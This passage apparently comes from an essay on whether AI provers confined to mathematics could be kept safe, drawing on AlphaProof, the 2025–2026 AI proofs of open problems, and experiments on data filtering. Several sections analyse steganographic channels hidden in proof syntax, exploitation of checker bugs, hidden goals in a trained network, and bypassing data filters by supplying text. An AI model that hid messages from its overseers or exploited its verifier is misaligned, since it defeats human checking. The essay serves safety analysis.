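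The proofs were also strange. Floris van Doorn, another Lean user, found that the proof of the second problem opens with an induction on the number 12, written as (10)+2, and then makes the whole substantive argument in the base case. Someone in the thread compared this with AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, which made pointless moves once it was winning. A penalty of one point per tactic would only slightly discourage such detours in a long proof. Kim Morrison, a mathematician and Lean developer, thought the odd syntax showed that AlphaProof had learned more from playing against Lean than from reading human proofs.

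### Which parts of AlphaProof are confined

AlphaProof's task is more strictly confined to mathematics than a chatbot's. It receives a formal statement and searches for a proof or disproof. The search takes place in Lean, as Wieser confirmed, with no underlying argument in English. The whole Olympiad set-up was less confined because it relied on Gemini to guess the answers.

The training data is where AlphaProof differs most from the old proposal. Human knowledge entered at almost every stage.

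| Source | What people contributed |
|---|---|
| Text and code | Notation, patterns of argument, and whatever else the authors wrote about |
| Human proofs in Lean | Examples of which tactic suits which goal |
| Lean's mathematical library | Definitions, and theorems that a proof can use |
| Practice problems | A choice of which questions are worth asking |
| Gemini | Translations and candidate answers from a model trained on much more than mathematics |

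One reader of the thread imagined a system more like AlphaZero that would receive only Lean's library and an instruction to prove theorems. AlphaProof instead started from problems that people had already set. AlphaGeometry was closer to the reader's idea because it trained on machine-generated problems.

So AlphaProof lacks the ignorance that was supposed to protect people from a mathematics-only system. Public code contains many comments, names and programs that handle files and networks, and a model trained on it might learn what a computer is. AlphaProof probably knows much less about people than Gemini does. The Olympiad result doesn't show whether AlphaProof needed the text and code, because the system that competed had learned from all of these sources.

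It is harder to tell whether AlphaProof's goal is confined. Its rewards came only from proofs and disproofs, but a trained network may not value what its builders rewarded. The design reduces this problem by keeping the search in hand-written code and using the network only for intuition, much as Yudkowsky had suggested. The network proposes tactics and estimates their value. AlphaProof's developers can read the search code and see that it looks for tactics with a high estimated value, but they can't read the network in the same way. A larger network might also plan internally before it proposes a tactic.

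People read AlphaProof's whole proofs, which contain far more information than the single bit a provability oracle returns. Van Doorn noticed that one proof has `u<|@@↑(((-a)))` where a person would write `u (-a)`. The extra symbols do nothing, but such oddities could carry a hidden message, just as Christiano's genie could hide one in its choice of proof. Nobody in the thread suggested that AlphaProof had hidden anything, but a reader who already finds the syntax baffling would have trouble noticing. Exporting the bare proof, as Lean's comparator tool does, removes differences in spelling, but a message could still be hidden in the choice of argument.

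### Agency inside the proof

Hubert and colleagues call AlphaProof an agent, the usual term in reinforcement learning for a system that chooses actions to earn reward. Within a proof, AlphaProof is also an agent in a stronger sense, because it chooses tactics for their expected effect on the outcome. Its Olympiad proofs make heavy use of a tactic called `suffices`, which replaces the current goal with a different one that would be enough to prove it. The prover must then show both that the new goal implies the old one and that the new goal is true. Using `suffices` is a small plan, because the extra work is worthwhile only if it makes the rest of the proof easier.

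AlphaProof acts only within a proof, and its only moves are tactics. Each attempt starts with a statement that somebody else chose and ends when AlphaProof finds a proof or disproof or reaches its compute limit. The network's weights carry over to the next problem, but unfinished plans do not. AlphaProof also gets no reward on one problem for being in a better position to solve another, so training never rewarded it for acquiring anything that would outlast the attempt.

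The argument that an AI with a mathematical goal would seize computers is right that computing power helps. AlphaProof took days to solve Olympiad problems that it might not have solved in an hour. But DeepMind's staff decided how much computing power it got. Its reward penalises tactics (proof steps) and gives no credit for acquiring computers, and none of its available moves can acquire them.

In test-time training, AlphaProof generates exercises for itself and trains on them to solve a particular problem. This looks more worrying because a person who did it would be pursuing a long-term aim, but AlphaProof's developers worked out that practice would help and programmed the system to do it. A more capable prover that arrived at the same idea on its own, and could act on it, would have a different kind of agency.

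The limits of the game are also only as reliable as Lean. Training rewards whatever Lean accepts, so if the search had found a fault like the kernel bug of July 2026, training would have made the system more likely to exploit it again. This would require no intent to deceive, because the search does not distinguish a false proof that Lean accepts from a short valid one. The blanks in the Olympiad statements posed a harmless version of the same problem, and the developers had to block some ways of filling them that would have defeated the purpose.

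### How much AlphaProof can show about a superintelligent prover

AlphaProof shows that a machine can reach a high level of competition mathematics without being able to act outside a proof assistant. In 2021 this was a conjecture, and Ngo and Yudkowsky both thought something like it was plausible. AlphaProof's success is evidence against the idea that any system able to find hard proofs must also pursue goals in the world.

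Its harmless record is much weaker evidence. Suppose AlphaProof's network did value something dangerous, such as the state of a memory cell in the machine that runs it. It would still have spent the competition proving theorems, because it had no idea how to get at the cell and no means of doing so. It would have behaved the same way with a safe goal, so by Bayes' rule its behaviour hardly changes the odds between the two. A harmless record would be informative only if the prover could do harm, and that is the kind of prover people would least like to test this way.

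Olympiad problems are also a limited sample of mathematics. In the 2024 thread, Buzzard noted that they can all be solved with a small, well-defined list of techniques, and that contestants never need calculus or group theory. Research can take months or years, and in his own area of number theory nobody could yet state the interesting conjectures in Lean. The AlphaProof paper also acknowledges limitations on other kinds of difficult problem, according to Nature Asia. A superintelligent mathematician would presumably invent definitions and develop theories over long periods, and AlphaProof did neither. Its success at proving given statements is therefore little evidence of whether a machine could do those jobs as safely.

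In the thread, Morrison gave a good reply to Bob's complaint, in Yudkowsky's dialogue, that his colleagues rarely knew which theorem they wanted. Researchers working on a large problem very commonly notice a smaller statement that looks true and would probably help. Morrison wrote that a machine that sometimes answered "yes" would be incredibly useful, even if nobody could understand its proof. Mathematicians in established fields often do know what they want proved, at least for the next lemma.

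In some fields, Buzzard's doubts about research did not hold up for long. AlphaProof Nexus, which DeepMind presented in May 2026, solved several of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, although *Quo Vadis?* (2026) notes that the solutions had not yet appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. By then, however, people were building such systems differently. Aarhus University, where a co-author of the Nexus paper works, describes the strongest current systems, including those that write formal proofs, as typically built around general-purpose models such as GPT Pro and Gemini Pro.

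## Why general-purpose models came to lead in mathematics, 2025 and 2026

DeepMind built AlphaProof only for formal proof. Within a year of its silver-medal score, general-purpose models had done better at the Olympiad without using Lean, and in 2026 such models went on to problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. People confined these models' task, and sometimes their output, to mathematics, but the developers had not confined the training data or the goal.

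### The 2025 Olympiad

In July 2025, experimental general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42, the threshold for a gold medal. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit of two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof had needed up to three days for some problems the year before.

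Lean can't check a proof written in ordinary language, so people had to mark the answers. The Olympiad's own coordinators marked DeepMind's, while OpenAI recruited three former medallists to mark its own, which makes OpenAI's score a little less secure. DeepMind had given its entry, a version of Gemini called Deep Think, extra training on proofs, a collection of good solutions and some general tips for Olympiad problems.

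Systems that write in Lean did almost as well as the general-purpose models. ByteDance's Seed-Prover earned 30 points, a silver-medal score, in three days, and solved a fifth problem after the deadline. Aristotle, from the American start-up Harmonic, also solved five. Neither they nor the two general-purpose models solved the sixth problem, in combinatorics. The general-purpose models were faster than Seed-Prover and, unlike the Lean systems, did not need a formal version of each question.

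### From known answers to open problems

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI, each with a definite answer that a program can check. The best model solved about 5% of them when Epoch launched the set in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship general-purpose model, scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. But a model can reach a right answer through a faulty argument, and the people who wrote these problems already knew the answers.

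The first big claim about unsolved problems was wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems left by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" there meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found published work that Bloom had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains. Finding such work is still useful, especially where the papers are scattered and their authors use different terms for the same thing, and a prover that knows only Lean's library can't do it.

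An OpenAI model later produced a new result on an Erdős problem about the maximum number of pairs among n points in the plane that can lie exactly one unit apart. It found an infinite family of arrangements better than those based on a square grid, which mathematicians had long believed were essentially the best possible. The number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n in the grid arrangements, but at least as fast as n¹⁺ᵟ, for some fixed δ greater than zero, in the new ones. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model and said it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or built a proof-search program around it.

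In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an early version of Astra in fields from coding theory to lattice cryptography. The text that Astra generated to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000, or $200 a problem, at OpenAI's prices for its Sol model. People then wrote the papers with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

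### Navier–Stokes

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem concerns equations for the motion of a fluid. For a fluid of constant density that nobody can compress, the main one is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu = f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force, such as stirring. The question is whether the speed can become infinite in finite time even if the fluid starts out moving smoothly and f is smooth.

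Anyone can choose a flow u that becomes infinitely fast, work out the left-hand side, and call the result f, but f will usually become infinite too. The hard part is to find a flow in which the terms on the left grow without limit but cancel so exactly that f stays smooth. OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spirals inward, getting longer and thinner as it speeds up.

According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), OpenAI's agents built on an approach from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had worked out how to stack infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that becomes singular. The flows' combined force was too rough to meet the prize conditions, and the agents found a way to make it smooth.

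OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the method in unusual detail. The company had been training a new internal model since 28 August, and on 1 September it set copies of it to work on all the open Millennium problems. The copies could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Staff told some groups of copies to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it doesn't. About 100 agents first solved a related problem for fluids without viscosity, and staff gave that solution to the groups working on Navier–Stokes. Staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect and pass on the best ideas from each group.

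A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof after 88 hours. Astra then took 17 hours to put it into Lean. The work on this one problem took 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion tokens of output. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars.

Mathematicians have had trouble learning anything from the result. Two weeks later, in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano said that the 166-page paper "is not written for humans". A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the proof in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two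 different proofs. Lean checked only one, so no program has verified the argument in the paper.

### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The results included a weak version of the Riemann hypothesis.

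The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because a sign error in one also affected the other two. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that it revised 14 more. In late November about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the rest to be correct or fixable but thought some would contain errors, perhaps serious ones.

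Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems that the model had failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Without them, nobody can tell which kinds of mathematics the model is bad at. Some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians suspected the model had thought them up itself. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the model did think them up, it was doing part of the job of coming up with questions, which Bob, in Yudkowsky's dialogue about a provability oracle, thought was most of the work.

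### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the problem over which humanity loses the solar system in Yudkowsky's 2001 story. He found the proof with an internal version of Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that nearly all of OpenAI's October results came from a simple prompt. Alpöge, by contrast, used his own expertise over many rounds of work with Claude. He chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps that he had not mastered. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he warned in a footnote that his own summary of those steps "might make zero sense".

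Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no written proof. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Lean proof on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Several separately written checkers accepted the exported proof.

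Two of those checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. The checks also ran on an inert file, which malicious code in the original could not affect. This is much better protection than Lean had in July, when the Collatz "disproof" got past two checkers. The guarantee still depends on the computers that run the checkers, but a false proof would get through only if faults caused every checker to accept it.

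Yudkowsky reacted by calling the hypothesis the obvious "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Nobody reported that Claude had tried to seize any computers for the proof, but this is weak evidence against the old resource argument, because Alpöge gave Claude the proof as a task, not as a final goal, and the computers Anthropic already had were enough to prove the theorem.

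People may have been able to prove it too. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof with other mathematicians months earlier. He wrote it without AI, and mathematicians were still working through it in late November.

### What others had confirmed by December 2026

Several other claims appeared in the same weeks. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a version of the Navier–Stokes result with no outside force, as described in Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. OpenAI claimed to have solved half of another Millennium problem, on the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* covers the review of that claim. On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about which algebraic expressions are hard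 to compute, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

| Result | Formal check | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with outside force | OpenAI released a Lean proof | A paper that matches the Lean proof, and the Clay Institute's review. The institute called the problem "apparently" settled |
| Yang–Mills, existence of the theory | Five physicists whom OpenAI had convened confirmed that the Lean code addresses the right problem | The 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released when the physicists reported, and the other half of the problem |
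| Riemann hypothesis | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified statement and proof | A written proof, and a decision on the prize |
| Navier–Stokes, no outside force | None | A data file needed to check a key step |
| VP ≠ VNP | Both companies released Lean proofs, and three independent checkers accepted Anthropic's | A documented review by mathematicians |

The Clay Institute considers a solution only after it has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said its rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

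### A general model plans and Lean checks

The usual way of combining a language model with Lean is to have the model write a sketch of the proof and then fill the gaps. Take the claim that n(n + 1) is always even, using the earlier definition of `IsEven`. A sketch might look like this:

```lean
theorem consecutive (n : Nat) : IsEven (n * (n + 1)) := by
  have h : IsEven n ∨ IsEven (n + 1) := sorry
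  cases h with
  | inl hn => sorry
  | inr hn => sorry
```

The word `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The `have` line proposes the lemma that either n or n + 1 is even, and the remaining lines handle those two cases. Lean accepts the outline with a warning, and a prover then works on the three gaps separately. If the planner had proposed the false lemma that n itself is always even, the prover could have refuted it with n = 1 and returned it to the planner for another attempt.

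Checking each step with Lean suits a model that is usually right but not always. Suppose a proof needs 50 steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time. If nobody checks the steps, the whole proof is correct only about 36% of the time. If Lean rejects wrong steps and the model gets one more independent try at each, the figure rises to about 98%. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts "fuzzy and statistical" models with Lean's very literal checker. The two work well together because the model can retry the steps Lean rejects.

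The specialised provers of 2025 already worked along these lines. Seed-Prover is a large language model that ByteDance trained to propose and prove lemmas in Lean. In its successor, Seed-Prover 1.5, one model writes a proof in ordinary language and another turns it into a Lean sketch. In Harmonic's Aristotle, a language model writes an informal proof and splits it into lemmas, and a search program like AlphaProof's looks for the formal proofs. AxiomProver, from the start-up Axiom, uses several cooperating agents. In the December 2025 Putnam, a hard competition for North American undergraduates, it solved most of the problems within the time limit and the rest over the next few days. It is less clear whether Harmonic and Axiom started from the weights of a general-purpose model.

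Sometimes the planner and the prover come from different companies. In January 2026 two amateurs settled Erdős problem 728 by having OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro find an argument and Aristotle formalise it. For Navier–Stokes, one of the best-known problems in mathematics, OpenAI did both jobs with its own general-purpose models, and Astra did the formalising in 17 hours. Formalising had been the specialists' main remaining advantage.

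### "Mathematical superintelligence"

Harmonic says it aims to build "mathematical superintelligence", meaning an AI that reasons better than people about mathematics and other quantitative subjects and proves its answers. Its chief executive, Tudor Achim, has said Aristotle is guaranteed not to hallucinate within the subjects it supports. The company hopes to sell this reliability to industries where a software fault can be very expensive or kill someone.

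This claim is about freedom from error, whereas the older proposal was about freedom from danger. A correct proof that some method breaks a widely used cipher could let whoever holds it do a great deal of damage, while an AI in a sealed room that gets half its theorems wrong is unreliable but harmless. Hansen's finding about Navier–Stokes also shows how easily a formal guarantee can seem to cover an accompanying explanation that nobody has formalised.

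The two aims overlap, because a checker that never accepts a false proof protects people from both honest mistakes and a hostile prover's lies. But Harmonic's guarantee concerns the finished proof, not the system that produced it, so it would hold even if Aristotle knew everything about human beings and wanted to escape.

Of the four kinds of confinement, today's version relies mostly on confining the output, and often does so only in part. Alpöge released only Lean code to the public, but he read Claude's reasoning in ordinary language throughout their work together. The code could also carry a large hidden message of the kind that worried Christiano. If each line could be written in only two equally good ways, the choices across 17 million lines could encode about two megabytes.

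### World knowledge or money

General-purpose models' lead matters to the proposal because it might mean that superhuman mathematics requires knowledge of the world. But it might only reflect that AI companies spent most of their money on general-purpose models. These explanations are hard to separate because both predict that the models with the broadest training would lead.

Money is part of the reason. A general-purpose model can answer emails, write software and do mathematics, so customers in every industry help pay for its training. A mathematics-only system has to recover its costs from people who want theorems. OpenAI noticed that a model it was already training was unusually good, and tried it on the Millennium problems four days after training began. It had not built the model for Navier–Stokes. Training is the expensive part, and revenue from other uses has already covered it.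 Using the trained model can be cheap, as the $200 a problem in August shows.

There is strong evidence that knowledge of existing mathematics matters to a prover. The Navier–Stokes proof extended the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The Yang–Mills proof built on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio wrote that Alpöge's Riemann proof "basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years". An AI that started from bare axioms would have had to rediscover all this. But a builder could train a prover on those papers and leave out newspapers, novels and chat logs, so none of these cases shows that a prover needs to know about anything except mathematics.

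If knowledge of the physical world made much difference, general-purpose models should do best in the parts of mathematics closest to it. They have had great success with fluids, but also with prime numbers and the complexity of algebraic expressions, which have no obvious connection to physical experience. This is mild evidence that physical intuition isn't the main reason for their lead. The evidence can't be stronger while OpenAI keeps its list of failures private.

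Broad training may also help less directly. The agents that solved Navier–Stokes divided up the work, criticised ideas, ran programs and sent each other millions of messages. Text about mathematics contains some examples of people working this way, but ordinary text and public code contain far more. A model trained only on journal articles would get finished proofs and few of the failed attempts behind them.

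The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman argues in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that even general-purpose models' training data leaves out the thinking that first produces a new concept, because people write ideas down only afterwards. He compares Abel, who proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of degree five, with Galois, whose theory explained why and transformed algebra. He thinks that AI has not yet shown it can do what Galois did, and that human creativity depends partly on having a body. If he is right, a mathematics-only system would be even further from inventing theories than a general-purpose one.

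Klainerman wrote in October, before the November proofs. Root.cz reports that several of the latest results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, and suggests that AI is now creating general mathematical tools as well as solving individual problems. That would count against Klainerman's view, but mathematicians have had only days to study the framework and may yet trace it to earlier work.

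A fair test would be to train two models with the same computing power, one on everything and one only on mathematics, and compare them on research problems. None of the announcements of 2025 and 2026 includes such a comparison at the scale of the leading models. Until somebody runs one, money and a wide knowledge of mathematics are enough to explain most of the record, and nobody has shown that a world model is needed.

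The proposal is therefore still possible in principle but commercially weak, and it would probably fail Hubinger's test of training competitiveness. A company that built a mathematics-only system now would pay for a training run on the scale of Astra's or Claude's, but discard most of the data and give up most of the customers. Its competitors would get mathematical ability as a by-product of training general-purpose models.

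## Experiments on whether mathematical skill stays in mathematics

No one has yet fully compared a general-purpose model with an equally large one trained only on mathematics, but smaller experiments test parts of that comparison. Some examine how far a system can get when trained on mathematics alone. Others examine whether developers can keep a subject out of a model, and whether training on mathematics changes what a model can do, or tries to do, in other areas.

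### Starting from axioms

The purest mathematics-only system would learn only from axioms and its own practice. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, an agent called Minimo, built before general-purpose models were good at mathematics. Minimo starts as a language model with random weights, so it has not been trained on any text. It receives the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory and has to generate its own problems.

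In each of five rounds, Minimo writes 200 conjectures, tries to prove them, and trains on the results. A random network would write gibberish, so a program allows it, at each step, only symbols that can still lead to a well-formed statement. Many of the resulting conjectures are false, such as 2 + 1 = 0, and Minimo could prove only 10 to 20% of its first ones. If it derives 2 + 1 = 3 while failing to prove 2 + 1 = 0, the training program treats the failed attempt as a successful proof of 2 + 1 = 3. When Poesia and colleagues switched this relabelling off, Minimo ended up writing only easy conjectures.

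With relabelling, the problems got harder. The longest proofs grew from 4 steps to 9 in group theory, from 5 to 11 in logic and from 4 to 7 in arithmetic. Minimo also got better at proving 35 theorems from a logic textbook and at solving 10 levels of a game that teaches Lean, none of which it had trained on. Only the final version could prove that succ(n) + m = succ(n + m), which is closely related to the theorem 0 + n = n.

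That is very far from research. Minimo is limited mainly because it doesn't keep its theorems. It has to prove everything from the axioms, and a proof without lemmas can be exponentially longer than one with them. Its harder conjectures are mostly just longer. In group theory, the conjecture with the longest proof in the last round was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). Here e is the element that changes nothing, so both sides equal e.

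The agent in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* does keep its theorems. It has three axioms of propositional logic and one rule, which derives Y from X and "X implies Y". Each attempt can use at most seven actions, and even "A implies A" takes five:

| Action | Formula |
|---|---|
| 1. Use the first axiom | A → (B → A) |
| 2. Use the first axiom again | A → ((B → A) → A) |
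| 3. Use the second axiom | (A → ((B → A) → A)) → ((A → (B → A)) → (A → A)) |
| 4. Apply the rule to lines 2 and 3 | (A → (B → A)) → (A → A) |
| 5. Apply the rule to lines 1 and 4 | A → A |

An agent limited to seven such actions would soon run out of things to prove. After each round of training, the algorithm picks some theorems that the agent can later use as single actions. It favors general theorems over special cases, and it also favors theorems that the agent has found once but has trouble proving again. After six rounds, the agent had discovered tens of thousands of theorems and had a library of 38.

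The agent's discoveries included 9 of 30 textbook problems, while OpenAI's GPT-5, in its strongest setting, solved about 7. This doesn't show that the small agent was better at logic, and its builders don't claim it was, because GPT-5 got one attempt at each problem in an awkward notation, while the agent had about 1.4 million practice steps in every round. GPT-5 solved more of the problems when it could use the agent's library. An agent given only three axioms and a rule thus produced lemmas that helped a general-purpose model, which is close to the role Sarma and Hay had in mind for their math oracles.

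These agents show that proving and even conjecturing can begin without any knowledge of the world, but not that the method reaches deep mathematics, and it is unclear what would lead them to it. A common way to make an agent explore is to reward it for reaching any new state. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) points out that this works for learning a maze but not for mathematics, where only some new statements are interesting.

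One alternative it considers is to base the reward on idealised versions of scientific or practical tasks, which would bring some of the outside world back into training. Another is to base the reward on a simple and natural class of purely mathematical problems, which would keep the system inside mathematics but require somebody to choose the class.

The Self-play Theorem Prover of 2025 starts from a language model instead of random weights, and the model sets problems for itself and solves them. According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), its conjectures still tend to crowd into a few topics, even when it begins with varied statements.

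### Geometry without human proofs

AlphaGeometry, the companion to AlphaProof at the 2024 Olympiad, got much further without human examples. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, which combines a language model with a symbolic engine. The engine uses fixed rules to deduce everything it can from the facts in a problem. If that doesn't produce a solution, the language model adds a point or line to the diagram, and the engine tries again.

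Suppose a triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The problem becomes easy once somebody adds D, the midpoint of BC, because the triangles ABD and ACD then have the same three side lengths. The hard part is thinking of D, which the problem doesn't mention.

The developers taught the model to find such points without showing it any human proofs. A program generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, and the engine deduced what followed from them. For each conclusion, the program traced which facts and points the proof had used. If the proof needed a point that wasn't needed to state the theorem, that point became an example of a useful addition. This produced over 100 million different theorems with proofs, about 9% of which needed extra points. None of the 30 Olympiad problems in the test was among them.

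| Solver | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Symbolic engine, with GPT-4 suggesting points | 15 |
| Symbolic engine, with rules of thumb written by people | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

GPT-4, then a leading general-purpose model, helped the program solve only one extra problem despite its broad training, while a model trained from scratch on random diagrams helped it solve eleven. This is the best evidence that a strong prover can do without a world model, at least in one branch of mathematics. People still supplied the rules of deduction and the list of constructions from which the program built its diagrams, including standard ones such as the centre of gravity of a triangle. Plane geometry also suits the method unusually well because an engine can quickly work out nearly everything that follows from a diagram, and number theory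 has no such engine.

Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, expanded the synthetic data to about 300 million theorems. The new system solved 42 of 50 Olympiad problems, against an average of 40.9 for gold medallists. Some of its language models were trained from scratch on synthetic geometry, and others started as versions of Gemini that had already learned from mathematical text. The two kinds of model learned slightly different skills, and the system solved more problems using both. So the models learned something from mathematical text that they hadn't learned from random diagrams. The experiment can't show whether text about the rest of the world would have added more.

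Results from a later system suggest that broad training mainly reduces the amount of specialised training needed. InternGeometry, described in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is an agent built on a large language model. It solved 44 of the same 50 problems after training on only 13,000 geometry examples, about 0.004% of the number that AlphaGeometry2 used. That figure excludes the text used to train the underlying language model, so the total amount of training data was not necessarily smaller. But a company that already has a general-purpose model doesn't need to repeat that earlier training. AlphaGeometry2, the specialised system, reached nearly the same score, so knowledge of the world wasn't necessary for this result.

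### Keeping one subject out

If a prover does need to learn from human text, its builders might at least remove the most dangerous parts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on about 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on all of it. For the others, a filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about one in twelve. A gentler version, used in the last stage of training, passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored the harmless ones.

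The researchers tested the effect of filtering with harmless questions about related biology. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did about as well as chance. On tests of general knowledge and common sense, they did about as well as the unfiltered model. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models' ignorance also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Safeguards added after training had lasted at most a tenth as long. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data, and someone with more data and patience could continue the training for longer.

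Giving the filtered models the missing information was a much easier way around the filter. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the models did well once they could read the relevant abstract alongside each question. They could understand and use facts they had lacked. A mathematics-only system might behave similarly if it could read ordinary text. One that knew nothing about a company's software could become dangerous as soon as an operator gave it the manual. Yudkowsky had predicted something like this when he said that a prover's reasoning skills would extend to other subjects. Keeping a system ignorant therefore protects people only if somebody also controls what it reads.

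Filtering may also be better at removing facts than habits. When other researchers had removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn facts and habits differently. A technical fact is precise and appears in few documents, so a filter can find nearly all of them, whereas a tendency such as going along with a harmful request doesn't depend on any particular fact. The builders of a mathematics-only system would want to keep out both knowledge of people and any inclination to deceive them.

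The experiment used small models and a single subject, and multiple-choice questions can't measure what somebody could do in a laboratory. More recent work suggests that size is not an obstacle. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge by filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the knowledge they wanted to keep. They trained models across a hundredfold range of sizes and found that filtering worked better on the larger ones. With filtering, the largest model needed 7,000 times as much computing power to learn the same amount about medicine. At that rate, a filtered model would need about 19 years of training to reach the level of medical knowledge an ordinary model reaches in one day.

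Both results are encouraging for anyone who wants a model to learn about everything except one subject. The builders of a mathematics-only system would instead keep one subject and leave out the rest. That is easier in one way, since they could list what to include and wouldn't need to recognise everything dangerous. But neither experiment shows how good at mathematics a model would be with so much left out.

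### What mathematical training improves

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a system that practises mathematics would get better at other things. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, measured this for language models. They further trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open general-purpose model, on about 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and got a reward when the final answer was correct. Both versions used the same problems, so any difference in scores should come from the method. The table gives scores in percent, for the stronger of the two imitation runs.

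| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions about a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved every one of these skills, if only slightly for following instructions. Imitation improved mathematics, planning and science but damaged the other three. To compare the methods, Huan and colleagues divided the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics:

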